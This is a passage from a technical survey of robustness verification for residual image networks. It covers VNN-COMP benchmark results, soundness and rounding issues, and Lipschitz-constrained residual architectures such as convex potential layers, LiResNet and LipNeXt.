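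Research teams propose the benchmarks, and many of these teams also enter a verifier. The team behind α,β-CROWN, which won the competition every year from 2024 to 2026, proposed all the residual image benchmarks discussed here.

### From CIFAR-10 to Tiny ImageNet

In 2021 the residual benchmark used two CIFAR-10 networks, one with two residual blocks and one with four. The α,β-CROWN team introduced larger networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in 2022. The team kept two of the four CIFAR-100 models for the 2024 competition (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*).

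Both CIFAR-100 networks have eight residual blocks and two linear layers. The medium one has 17 convolutional layers and the large one has 19, and their sizes range from 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The team calls the large one almost identical to a standard ResNet-18, but it must have fewer channels, since the ResNet-18 that Liu and Goh trained on CIFAR-10 had 11.2 million weights. The Tiny ImageNet network also has eight blocks and 17 convolutional layers, with 3.6 million parameters. Each benchmark has 200 instances with a 100-second limit, and in each instance the verifier must determine whether the network is robust around one test image.

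Support for these networks has grown. In 2024 three tools proved at least one CIFAR-100 instance, and in 2026 seven did. Some established tools added it late. The developers of nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University, listed "some support for residual connections" among their improvements for 2026 and did not enter the tool in either of these benchmarks.

Skip connections alone do not make an instance hard. In the LinearizeNN benchmark, the output of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft must stay close to a linear function of its input. When Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak designed the benchmark, the file format could not relate outputs to inputs, so they added a skip connection that carries the inputs to the output layer. Nine tools, including nnenum, got full marks on its 60 instances in 2026. These networks have only four inputs, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-100 image.

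### The 2026 results

The table shows how many of each benchmark's 200 instances each tool proved or falsified, according to Ladner and colleagues. A dash means the tool did not enter or settled no instances. The last column covers the vision transformers, for which no tool reported a valid counterexample.

| Tool | CIFAR-100, proved | CIFAR-100, falsified | Tiny ImageNet, proved | Tiny ImageNet, falsified | Vision transformers, proved |
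|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 127 | 33 | 139 | 38 | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 125 | 33 | 139 | 39 | 111 |
| NeuralSAT | 104 | 33 | 100 | 36 | 63 |
| NNV | 93 | 12 | 80 | 10 | – |
| Bright | 89 | 33 | 104 | 36 | – |
| PyRAT | 88 | 31 | 75 | 35 | 70 |
| ACT | 35 | 14 | – | – | 200 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 33 | 0 | 35 | – |
| n2v | 0 | 32 | 0 | 35 | 20 |

The two leading tools were nearly level on the ResNets. α,β-CROWN settled two more CIFAR-100 instances than Vibecheck, and Vibecheck found one more counterexample on Tiny ImageNet. Even the best tool left 40 instances unsolved on CIFAR-100 and 22 on Tiny ImageNet.

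The tools differ mainly in how much they can prove. SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen wrote as a minimal baseline, runs a PGD attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting any ReLUs. It found as many CIFAR-100 counterexamples as the winner but proved nothing on either ResNet benchmark. The leading tools add branch and bound, which seems to account for most of their advantage here.

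Vibecheck was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques, such as tuned ReLU slopes and integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a graphics processor. Its developers describe the solver as "maybe new". Vibecheck came second overall with 2,278.6 of a possible 2,400 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 2,344.0. The organisers marked none of its answers wrong.

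α,β-CROWN missed the maximum score on only three of the 24 benchmarks in the main track. These were Tiny ImageNet, the vision transformers and SoundnessBench, a test for false proofs, and all three include networks with skip connections. On Tiny ImageNet it fell short by a single instance. Its low score on the transformers depends on whether one believes the 200 proofs from ACT.

### Why these are not certified accuracies

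The proof rate of 63.5% (127 of 200 instances) is not the network's certified accuracy, because the α,β-CROWN team selected the images. To make the benchmark harder, it removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. It also chose how many images with known adversarial examples to keep, about 18%, so that the benchmark could expose false proofs. The 33 falsified instances therefore mostly reflect the design of the benchmark.

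Suppose a network classifies 600 of 1,000 test images correctly, and CROWN immediately proves 350 of these. The filter removes those 350, and the benchmark is a sample of the remaining 250. A verifier that proves 63.5% of the sample would prove about 159 of the 250, for a certified accuracy of (350 + 159)/1,000, or 50.9%. If CROWN had immediately proved a different number of images, the same benchmark result would correspond to a different certified accuracy.

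The team used CROWN's bounds while training the CIFAR-100 ResNets, which tends to make a network easier to verify. The results are therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to verify a ResNet trained only for accuracy.

### Comparing one year with another

On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN settled 149 instances in 2024, 129 in 2025 and 160 in 2026. The images may have changed from year to year, so these counts don't show that the tool got worse and then better. Other benchmarks did change. α,β-CROWN settled all 62 instances of a benchmark on aircraft maintenance every year, but 30 of the properties were true in 2024, 39 in 2025 and 45 in 2026.

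Results on the ACAS Xu benchmark can be compared across years because it always consists of the same 186 combinations of network and property. α,β-CROWN settled all of them in each of the three years. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, settled 184, then 185, then 186. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, settled 97, then 110, then 177. The benchmark cannot measure progress on residual networks, because the better tools had no room left to improve on it and its networks have no skip connections.

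### Small vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The competition's benchmark has two vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. One has two layers and cuts the image into four patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Each has between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and classifies about 60% of unaltered test images correctly. Every instance uses ε = 1/255.

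The α,β-CROWN team made these models shallow and narrow and replaced the usual normalization with batch normalization, which is easier to bound. The attention sublayers still contain softmax and nonlinear products. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances, about the same share as on CIFAR-100, although the CIFAR-100 ResNets have at least 30 times as many parameters. The two benchmarks did not sample equally hard instances, but the comparison suggests that parameter count is a poor predictor of difficulty.

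ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported a proof for all 200 instances. No other tool proved more than 123, so the result would be remarkable if the proofs are correct, but the scores don't show whether they are. The α,β-CROWN team excluded images for which a strong PGD attack found a counterexample, and it warns that the benchmark therefore "may not be able to reflect soundness issues in verifiers". A program that always answered "proved" would also have scored 2,000 points. On CIFAR-100, the same program would have been wrong at least 33 times and scored at most −3,280.

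ACT's other results give reason for doubt. It proved only 35 CIFAR-100 instances, and the organisers marked ten of its answers on other benchmarks as wrong. Its method may still suit transformers unusually well. Its developers built in a check that compares the computed bounds with sampled runs of the network, but sampling can miss errors. In 2024 the α,β-CROWN team discovered that another verifier, Marabou, was unsound on this benchmark. Marabou passed part of the problem to the commercial solver Gurobi, which could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected.

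### Hidden counterexamples

SoundnessBench is designed to expose false proofs. The α,β-CROWN team built it around a plain network and a residual one, both with simple, widely supported operations, and planted counterexamples that attacks such as PGD are unlikely to find. A quick attack is therefore unlikely to stop a buggy verifier from claiming a false proof.

The 2026 version had 60 instances, and the counterexamples were hard to find. SuperSimple's PGD attack found none, PyRAT found 7, NeuralSAT found 13, Vibecheck found 39 and α,β-CROWN found 45. Five tools each proved 14 instances, which suggests that these 14 properties are true and the other 46 are false. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers. α,β-CROWN gave one, its only wrong answer in the main track, and without the penalty it would have placed first on its own team's benchmark.

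A tool can be penalised for reasons other than an unsound proof method. In 2024 the organisers penalised NeuralSAT for many correct answers because it wrote its counterexamples in an unexpected format. It finished last with no points, and Brix and colleagues report that it would have come second if the format problem had been fixed. In 2026 a new tool called Agate had 955 wrong answers, largely because a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it had found.

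### Counterexamples at the boundary

In 2025 the organisers found that the same input can produce different outputs on different hardware because of rounding, so a counterexample that works on a team's machine may fail when the organisers rerun it. They therefore published two sets of scores in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). For one set, the property had to fail exactly in the rerun. For the other, they allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

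This tiny difference reversed the CIFAR-100 ranking. NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 instances, and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples. That makes 219 answers for 200 instances, so the tools contradicted each other on at least 19. Under the exact rule, both tools got full points for all of these answers, and NNV came first. Under the tolerant rule, the organisers counted 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong, and NNV came last with −1,140 points.

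NNV claimed a proof for all 171 instances without a known counterexample, including many that no other tool could prove, and for 19 of the 29 with one. This pattern makes it hard to believe that NNV was right about any of the 19, although it is possible in principle, since a counterexample that needs a tolerance may not be a real one. The pattern could be explained by NNV's use of conformal prediction, a statistical method that works better on large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. In 2026 NNV proved 93 CIFAR-100 instances and received no penalty on them.

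SoundnessBench had the same problem in 2025. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 instances, but under the exact rule NeuralSAT still got credit for proving 12 of those instances, and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, got credit for proving 18. Under the tolerant rule, NeuralSAT's total of wrong answers rose by 12 and CORA's by 18.

The organisers changed the rules again for 2026. They no longer allow any tolerance on the input, because a slightly larger set of images is a different problem, and a property can hold on the original set but fail on the larger one. For the output, there are now three outcomes:

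- If the property fails exactly in the organisers' rerun, the counterexample earns full points and any tool that claimed a proof is penalised.
- If it misses by at most 0.0001, the counterexample earns full points but does not count against anyone else.
- If it misses by more, the answer is wrong.

If a wrong class leads by 0.00003 on a team's graphics processor but trails by 0.00002 in the rerun, the team still gets its 10 points, and so does a team that claimed a proof. This is fair to both teams, but it means two contradictory answers can both count as correct.

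### Rounding in the deployed network

Rounding also affects the proofs. Computers usually store a network's values as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged because each sum rounds back to 16,777,216, but adding 2 at once gives 16,777,218. Different programs add the terms of a convolution in different orders, and the discrepancies build up over many layers.

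*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which rounding makes a true property false. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would prove that the function never decreases, and the proof would be wrong about the program that runs.

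One remedy is to verify that program directly. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 short C programs, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, an incorrect one on 3%, and no verdict on the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. The large CIFAR-100 ResNet has about 22 times as many parameters as the largest network in this test.

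Some neural network verifiers, such as GPUPoly, account for rounding errors in the bounds they compute. PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness on a CPU, but in 2026 they entered it on a machine with a GPU. The competition results are therefore best read as applying to idealised networks, and a property that holds by a very small margin could fail in practice.

### Proofs that another program can check

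Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. When a verifier claims a proof, it outputs only "unsat", so trusting the result means trusting the whole verifier, which may have many thousands of lines of code. This is a particular concern for a tool like Vibecheck, which an AI agent mostly wrote, but the bugs in NeuralSAT, Marabou and Agate show that it also applies to tools written by people.

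Alternatively, the verifier could output a proof that a much simpler program can check. Bound propagation suits this well because finding good slopes α and split variables β takes a long search, but any allowed values give a valid bound. A checker could take the final values from the verifier, repeat only the last backward pass in exact arithmetic, and confirm that the bound is positive. If the verifier split any ReLUs, the checker would also have to confirm that the cases together cover every possibility.

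For a large residual network, such a record could become very long, because each limit on the input of an unstable ReLU needs its own justification and branch and bound can add many thousands of cases. The competition still did not require tools to supply proofs in 2026. Ladner and colleagues describe that requirement as a longer-term goal, as the organisers had the year before.

### How large the benchmarks are

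The competition's ResNets are much smaller than the networks that made the architecture famous. The table compares them with a standard ImageNet ResNet-50, which is not part of the competition.

| Network | Skip connections | Parameters | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | no | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | yes | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | yes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
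| Tiny ImageNet ResNet | yes | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| ResNet-50 | yes | 25.5 million | 150,528 |
| VGG-16 | no | 138 million | 150,528 |

ResNet-50 has nearly seven times as many parameters as the largest of the competition's ResNets, and its input has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-100 image. It has about 9 million ReLUs, more than nine times the number of neurons in the largest network that GPUPoly verified. Each block in its first stage outputs 56 · 56 · 256 = 802,816 values. A full table of coefficients between the outputs of two such blocks would take 2.6 terabytes, about 100 times the memory of the competition's graphics processor. Storing only the coefficients that can be nonzero reduces this to about 7 gigabytes for neighbouring blocks, but the saving shrinks as a backward pass crosses more layers.

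In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances of the VGG-16 benchmark, and three other tools proved at least 15. VGG-16 is a plain network, so the results don't show how well verifiers handle skip connections. Its parameter count is also a misleading guide to whether verifiers can handle networks of this size, because about 124 million of the 138 million parameters are in the three fully connected layers at the end.

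The VGG-16 properties also differ from those in the CIFAR-100 benchmark, where every pixel can change at once. Some VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change. Such a change affects 9 of the 50,176 grid positions after the first 3×3 convolution and 25 after the second. The values at all other positions are known constants, so the verifier doesn't need to bound them. Other VGG-16 properties allow all 150,528 input values to change, so the benchmark does show that bound propagation can run on a network of this size. The VGG-16 time limits are also longer, averaging 20 minutes per instance instead of 100 seconds.

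## 2019 to 2026: residual blocks designed so that guarantees are easier to prove

The competition's verifiers take a finished network and search for a proof, while other researchers have changed the network so that a proof needs little or no search. Most of their designs limit the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. Distances here are ℓ2 unless another norm is specified.

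### How far a residual block can stretch a distance

Suppose the branch F of a block y = x + F(x) has Lipschitz constant L. For two inputs x and x′, the triangle inequality gives

‖y − y′‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + L) · ‖x − x′‖

so the block's constant is at most 1 + L. The constants of successive blocks multiply. Eight blocks therefore stretch a distance by at most (1 + L)^8, which is 256 for L = 1 and about 2.14 for L = 0.1. Eight plain layers with a constant of 1 stretch it by at most 1, so this rule gives a worse guarantee for a residual network than for a plain one built from the same layers.

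The rule is loose when the branch cancels part of its input. If the branch computes −0.9x, the rule gives a bound of 1.9, but the block computes 0.1x, so its true constant is 0.1. Interval arithmetic was 19 times too wide on the same block for the same reason.

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to whole architectures. For a branch with two weight matrices, the factor per block is 1 + ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. From such formulas the paper derives a trend of increasing robustness from DenseNet-121 through VGG-16 and ResNet-18 to a vision transformer. But upper bounds cannot establish an order, because the true constants may lie anywhere below them. The paper also notes that trained weights can change the ranking.

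### From a margin to a certificate

A known Lipschitz constant turns a single run of the network into a proof. Let K be the constant of the whole network, and let the margin M be the winning class's score minus the highest rival score. If the input moves by a distance d, the list of scores moves by at most K · d. The gap between two scores shrinks fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, and then it shrinks by √2 · K · d. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

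d < M / (√2 · K)

With a margin of 2, the eight blocks above would give a certified radius of 0.66 for L = 0.1 and 0.0055 for L = 1 (ignoring the other layers). The program needs no backward pass and splits no ReLUs.

A large margin alone doesn't show that a network is robust. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these methods, compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant K of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34. Multiplying all the scores by 10 doesn't help, because it also multiplies K by 10. Training has to enlarge the margin while K stays fixed, usually with a loss that penalises any margin smaller than √2 · K · ε.

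### Blocks that can run in reverse

If L is below 1, the triangle inequality also gives a lower limit:

‖y − y′‖ ≥ (1 − L) · ‖x − x′‖

Two different inputs then never produce the same output, and a program can recover the input from the output y by repeating x ← y − F(x). For example, if F(x) = 0.5 · ReLU(x) and the output is 3, starting from x = 3 gives 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and 2.0625, which approach the correct input, 2. The procedure always converges because each repetition multiplies the error by at most L, which is less than 1.

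Invertible residual networks, or i-ResNets, use this fact by keeping the Lipschitz constant L of every branch strictly below 1. L = 1 is not enough to guarantee invertibility. For example, the block x − ReLU(x) has a branch with L = 1 and maps every positive input to 0, so those inputs cannot be recovered from the output.

### Checking only the boundary of the input set

Invertibility allows a different kind of proof, in which a verifier checks only the boundary of the input set. A continuous invertible function with one input and one output either always rises or always falls. Its values on [0, 1] therefore lie between its values at 0 and 1, so the verifier only needs to check those two points. In higher dimensions, a continuous function with a continuous inverse maps the boundary of the input set onto the boundary of the output set. Any weighted sum of the outputs reaches its largest value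 on the output boundary, so the verifier can find that value without checking the interior of the input set.

*Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) builds a method on this property. The method can use any existing technique to bound the outputs on the boundary. It reports "safe" if the bounds lie inside the safe set and "unknown" otherwise.

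Their theorem allows any safe set that is simply connected, meaning that every loop inside it can shrink to a point within the set. This condition is too weak in three or more dimensions. For example, a thick hollow shell is simply connected, but a solid ball can have its whole surface inside the shell and its centre in the hollow, outside the safe set. The argument holds for boxes and other convex safe sets, which cover the usual queries.

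Liang and colleagues' first example is a small network with two inputs, five hidden neurons and two outputs, where the input set is a square. Interval bounds were too loose on both the whole square and its four undivided edges. Dividing each edge into 100 parts gave 400 segments to check, compared with 10,000 cells in a 100 by 100 grid over the square, and those segments were enough to prove the property. The network has no skip connections, and they had to show separately that it is invertible on this square. They used interval arithmetic to prove that the determinant of its derivative matrix is never zero there. That test requires a smooth activation function, so it does not work for ReLU networks.

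The method suits controllers with a few inputs but not image classifiers, because the saving disappears in high dimensions. With n inputs and k parts along each axis, the input set has k^n cells and its boundary has 2n · k^(n−1) pieces. Checking the boundary takes less work only if k is greater than 2n. In the example, n = 2 and k = 100, so the boundary has 4% as many pieces. For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072, so each axis would need more than 6,144 parts, which would produce far too many pieces to check. Without any division, the verifier would have to bound 6,144 faces instead of one box, and each face would still leave 3,071 values free to vary.

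An invertible network also needs as many outputs as inputs, whereas a classifier turns thousands of pixel values into a few scores. *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) relaxes this requirement by using open maps, functions for which every boundary point of the output set comes from a boundary point of the input set. This covers some networks whose layers never get wider. A plain ReLU layer is not an open map, because it sends all negative values to 0. But x + 0.5 · ReLU(x) sends different negative values to different outputs, so a stack of i-ResNet blocks followed by a linear layer with independent outputs is an open map even with ReLUs. The skip connection makes the proof method valid here, although the problem with dimensions remains.

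### Borrowing a proof from a differential equation

A residual network with small enough branches approximates a differential equation, so a proof about one might also apply to the other. Suppose a verifier shows that the equation's outputs are always inside the acceptable set and at least δ from its boundary. If the network's outputs always differ from the equation's by less than δ, the network's outputs are acceptable too.

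The second condition needs an error bound. For N Euler steps between times 0 and 1, a standard one is

error ≤ M/(2N) · (e^K − 1)/K

where K is the Lipschitz constant of the equation's right-hand side and M limits how quickly the solution's rate of change can itself change. For dx/dt = x and ten steps, K is 1 and M is e. The bound gives 0.23, and the actual error is 0.12.

*Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (2026) bounds the gap between residual networks and the corresponding neural ODEs. Avelin and Nyström also bounded the gap between the two models' derivatives with respect to the weights, which matters for training.

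Such bounds can require very deep networks because of the factor e^K. With M = 1 and an allowed error of 0.01, the bound requires 86 blocks if K = 1 and about 110,000 if K = 10. It does not apply directly to an ordinary ResNet, whose branches lack the factor of 1/N.

*Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) applies a related method to a physical model rather than a residual network. It replaces a complicated dynamical system with a neural ODE and certifies a limit on the difference between the two. If the neural ODE is safe even allowing for that difference, the original system is safe too.

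*Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023) verifies neural ODEs by passing bounds through the numerical solver. Each solver step is a weighted sum of network outputs, much like a residual block. Verification is complicated mainly because the solver chooses its step size based on the input, so different images can lead to different sequences of steps. The verifier, GAINS, stores all the possible sequences in one graph.

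GAINS in effect treats the differential equation as a family of residual networks, the reverse of proving a property of the equation and transferring it to a network. For a finite ResNet, there is little reason to start from the equation, because bound propagation can handle the blocks directly without adding an error term. No proof about a standard trained ResNet appears to rely on this kind of transfer.

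### A residual layer that never stretches a distance

The 1 + L rule treats the shortcut and the branch as if they always pushed in the same direction. The convex potential layer, introduced in 2022, makes the branch push back:

y = x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀσ(Wx + b)

Here σ is ReLU and Wᵀ is the transpose of W. The branch uses the same weights twice, which keeps the layer's Lipschitz constant at 1 or below. To see why, suppose two inputs differ by d and their values after the ReLUs differ by s, and let c = 2/‖W‖².

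1. The outputs differ by d − cWᵀs, whose squared length is ‖d‖² − 2c(Wd)·s + c²‖Wᵀs‖².
2. Each ReLU's output moves in the same direction as its input and by no more than its input. For every neuron, the input change times the output change is therefore at least the output change squared. Adding these up gives (Wd)·s ≥ ‖s‖².
3. Wᵀ stretches s by at most ‖W‖, so the last term in step 1 is at most c²‖W‖²‖s‖², which equals 2c‖s‖².
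4. The middle term is at most −2c‖s‖², so the two terms together are never positive, and ‖y − y′‖ ≤ ‖d‖.

With one neuron, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2 · ReLU(x) = −|x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. The branch alone has a constant of 2, so the general rule would give a bound of 3 for one layer. For eight such layers, the bound would be 3⁸ = 6,561 instead of 1.

The layer is named after the convex function whose gradient is Wᵀσ(Wx + b). Each layer takes one gradient descent step on that function. If the step is small enough, it never moves two points further apart. The factor 2/‖W‖² is the largest step size that guarantees this.

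Plain ReLU layers handle the same example badly. A plain network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but its two weight matrices each have a spectral norm of √2. The product of the norms is 2, so the certified radius is half what the function's true Lipschitz constant of 1 would give. Brau and colleagues report a 2025 theorem that residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with the same constant as closely as desired on a closed, bounded set. Networks without skip connections can also avoid the loss of certified radius by using activation functions that sort their inputs or take absolute values.

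*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) controls a sum by scaling it down. It divides a sum of N outputs by N, so adding two paths with Lipschitz constants of 1 gives a constant of at most 1. In a chain of residual blocks, this would halve the shortcut at every block, which made a 110-layer network train poorly in the 2016 experiments by He and colleagues. The method is therefore better suited to networks with only a few additions.

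A certificate is valid only if the program computes ‖W‖ correctly. Many programs use the power method, which repeatedly applies W and its transpose to a vector and approaches the norm from below. An estimate that is 1% too low makes the step in the convex potential layer too long, and the layer's Lipschitz constant can then reach 1.04. Over 32 layers, these constants could multiply to almost 3.6. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, so its estimates are not too low. SLL, a later variant of the layer, replaces ‖W‖² with directly computable sums of absolute values.

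Brau and colleagues also report that other researchers formally checked a certifier from this field and found exploitable errors in its reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

### Linear residual layers

LiResNet simplifies the residual block further by making the residual branch linear. The block adds its input to the output of a single convolution, and the activation function comes after the sum. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), which introduced LiResNet, argues that the usual residual branches may be poorly suited to Lipschitz certification.

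Kaiming He and colleagues had rejected this kind of branch in 2015 because it reduces the sum to a single linear layer, W + I. That reduction helps certification because the program can estimate the norm of W + I directly, which accounts for cancellation between W and I, instead of adding 1 to the norm of W. For W = −0.9, this gives 0.1 instead of 1.9. Training penalises the product of these norms over all blocks.

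After training, an engineer can remove the skip connection by adding 1 to the appropriate weight at the centre of each kernel. This leaves a plain network, so the skip connection can only have affected training. It is probably used because it makes each block start close to the identity.

LiResNet was the first network with deterministic robustness guarantees on ImageNet. An older method, randomized smoothing, also works on ImageNet, but it classifies thousands of noisy copies of each image, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

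*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the strongest later results. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 without additional training images. Certified accuracy is for the ℓ2 norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Network | Skip connections | Parameters | Standard | ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 | ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex potential layers | nonlinear branch | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
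| SLL | nonlinear branch | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | linear branch | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| LipNeXt | none | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

LiResNet did better than the larger network of convex potential layers at every radius, and better than SLL at all but the largest. But these networks differ in more than their layers. A comparison of seven ways to limit the Lipschitz constant, using similar model sizes and extra images from a generative model, found much smaller differences, with certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 ranging from 76.4% to 78.3%. SLL, the only one with a nonlinear residual branch, reached 76.8%, while LiResNet's method of measuring and penalising the norm reached 78.1%.

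BRO has the highest figure of the seven, 78.3%. Its linear layers compute x − 2Px, where P projects x onto a learned subspace. This is a reflection, so it preserves distances exactly. The formula has the same form as a residual block, but it is equivalent to multiplying x by a single orthogonal matrix, so whether it counts as a skip connection is debatable.

### LipNeXt and depth without a shortcut

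A LipNeXt block multiplies the channels by orthogonal matrices, shifts some of them by one pixel, and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the results. Each operation has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the block's equations do not add the input back at the end.

This network still trains at depths where plain networks used to fail. Hu and colleagues tested different depths on 400 of the ImageNet classes. Standard accuracy rose from 30.7% with 8 layers to 45.8% with 32 and 47.5% with 128. Certified accuracy at ε = 1 rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.2% with 32, but only to 26.8% with 128. Orthogonal matrices preserve the size of the gradient, which is probably why this network doesn't need a shortcut. Balduzzi and colleagues had also initialized their very deep plain networks with orthogonal matrices.

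The results on all 1,000 ImageNet classes are below. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Standard, ε = 36/255 | Certified, ε = 36/255 | Standard, ε = 1 | Certified, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet, built from BRO layers | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
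| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt has about 40 times as many parameters as LiResNet, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain comes from its design. Its main practical advantage is that it can scale to this size. Training a billion-parameter version took 8.9 minutes per pass through the data on eight processors, less time than BRONet, which is a twelfth of the size. Part of the speed comes from using lower-precision arithmetic and truncating the series used for matrix updates. As Brau and colleagues point out, this makes the guarantee depend on the precision of the whole training process.

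The guarantees still cover only small changes to an image. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, and an ℓ2 change of 36/255 can move a single value by 36 brightness levels or, spread evenly, move every value by less than a tenth of a level. These networks' standard accuracy is also well below the 77% of ResNet-50, a much smaller network from 2015.

### Interval training and the seven-layer CNN

Lipschitz networks suit the ℓ2 norm. For the ℓ∞ norm, where every pixel value may change by up to ε, the best training methods use interval bounds, and residual networks are not the standard choice for them. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network, as the de facto standard for evaluating these methods.

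The methods differ in how they combine intervals with attacks. Training on full interval bounds gives networks that are easy to verify but less accurate on ordinary images. MTL-IBP therefore minimises a weighted average of the loss from interval bounds and the loss on attacked images. SABR instead runs an attack and computes intervals only for a smaller box around the point the attack found. SABR's bounds cover only part of the allowed set, so they prove nothing during training, and a complete verifier has to check the finished network.

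The 2026 competition included a benchmark drawn from six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues report α,β-CROWN's results on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. All radii use the ℓ∞ norm.

| Data and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
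| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 ran out of time, and those attempts used 832 hours of computation. The benchmark has 60 instances, ten from each network, chosen to range from ones that took a few seconds to ones that timed out.

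Timeouts make the two networks in the first rows hard to compare. A misclassified image already counts as a counterexample, so timeouts occur only on correctly classified images, which may or may not be robust. The share of robust images is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the ordinary CNN-7 and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one. The wide network may be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

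For a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 is roughly comparable to an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, because it covers every change of up to 1.94 brightness levels in all 3,072 values at once. It also covers larger changes to a few pixels, so it is a more demanding guarantee overall. The largest LipNeXt for CIFAR-10, trained with generated images, certified 55.8% of the test images at this ℓ2 radius and had a standard accuracy of 92.7%.

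The training method has mattered more than skip connections. On Tiny ImageNet, Xu, Shi and colleagues reached at best 15.9% certified accuracy in 2020, using a WideResNet. A plain seven-layer network now reaches 28.35% at the same radius. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, certified accuracy has risen only about two percentage points since their plain network reached 33.4%. Kaulen and colleagues likewise conclude that performance at larger radii has stalled, and that well-tuned versions of the oldest methods remain competitive there.

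Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly choose training settings using the test images. When the team used separate images instead, the results were always worse, so published figures in this field are somewhat too high.

Interval arithmetic gives a possible reason to prefer plain networks for this kind of training. The width of the interval for x + F(x) is the sum of the widths for x and F(x), so it can never be narrower than the interval for x. Eight plain layers that each halve their input reduce the width to 1/256, while eight blocks with identity shortcuts cannot reduce it, whatever their weights. In a residual network, only the layers without an identity shortcut, such as those between stages, can make the intervals narrower.

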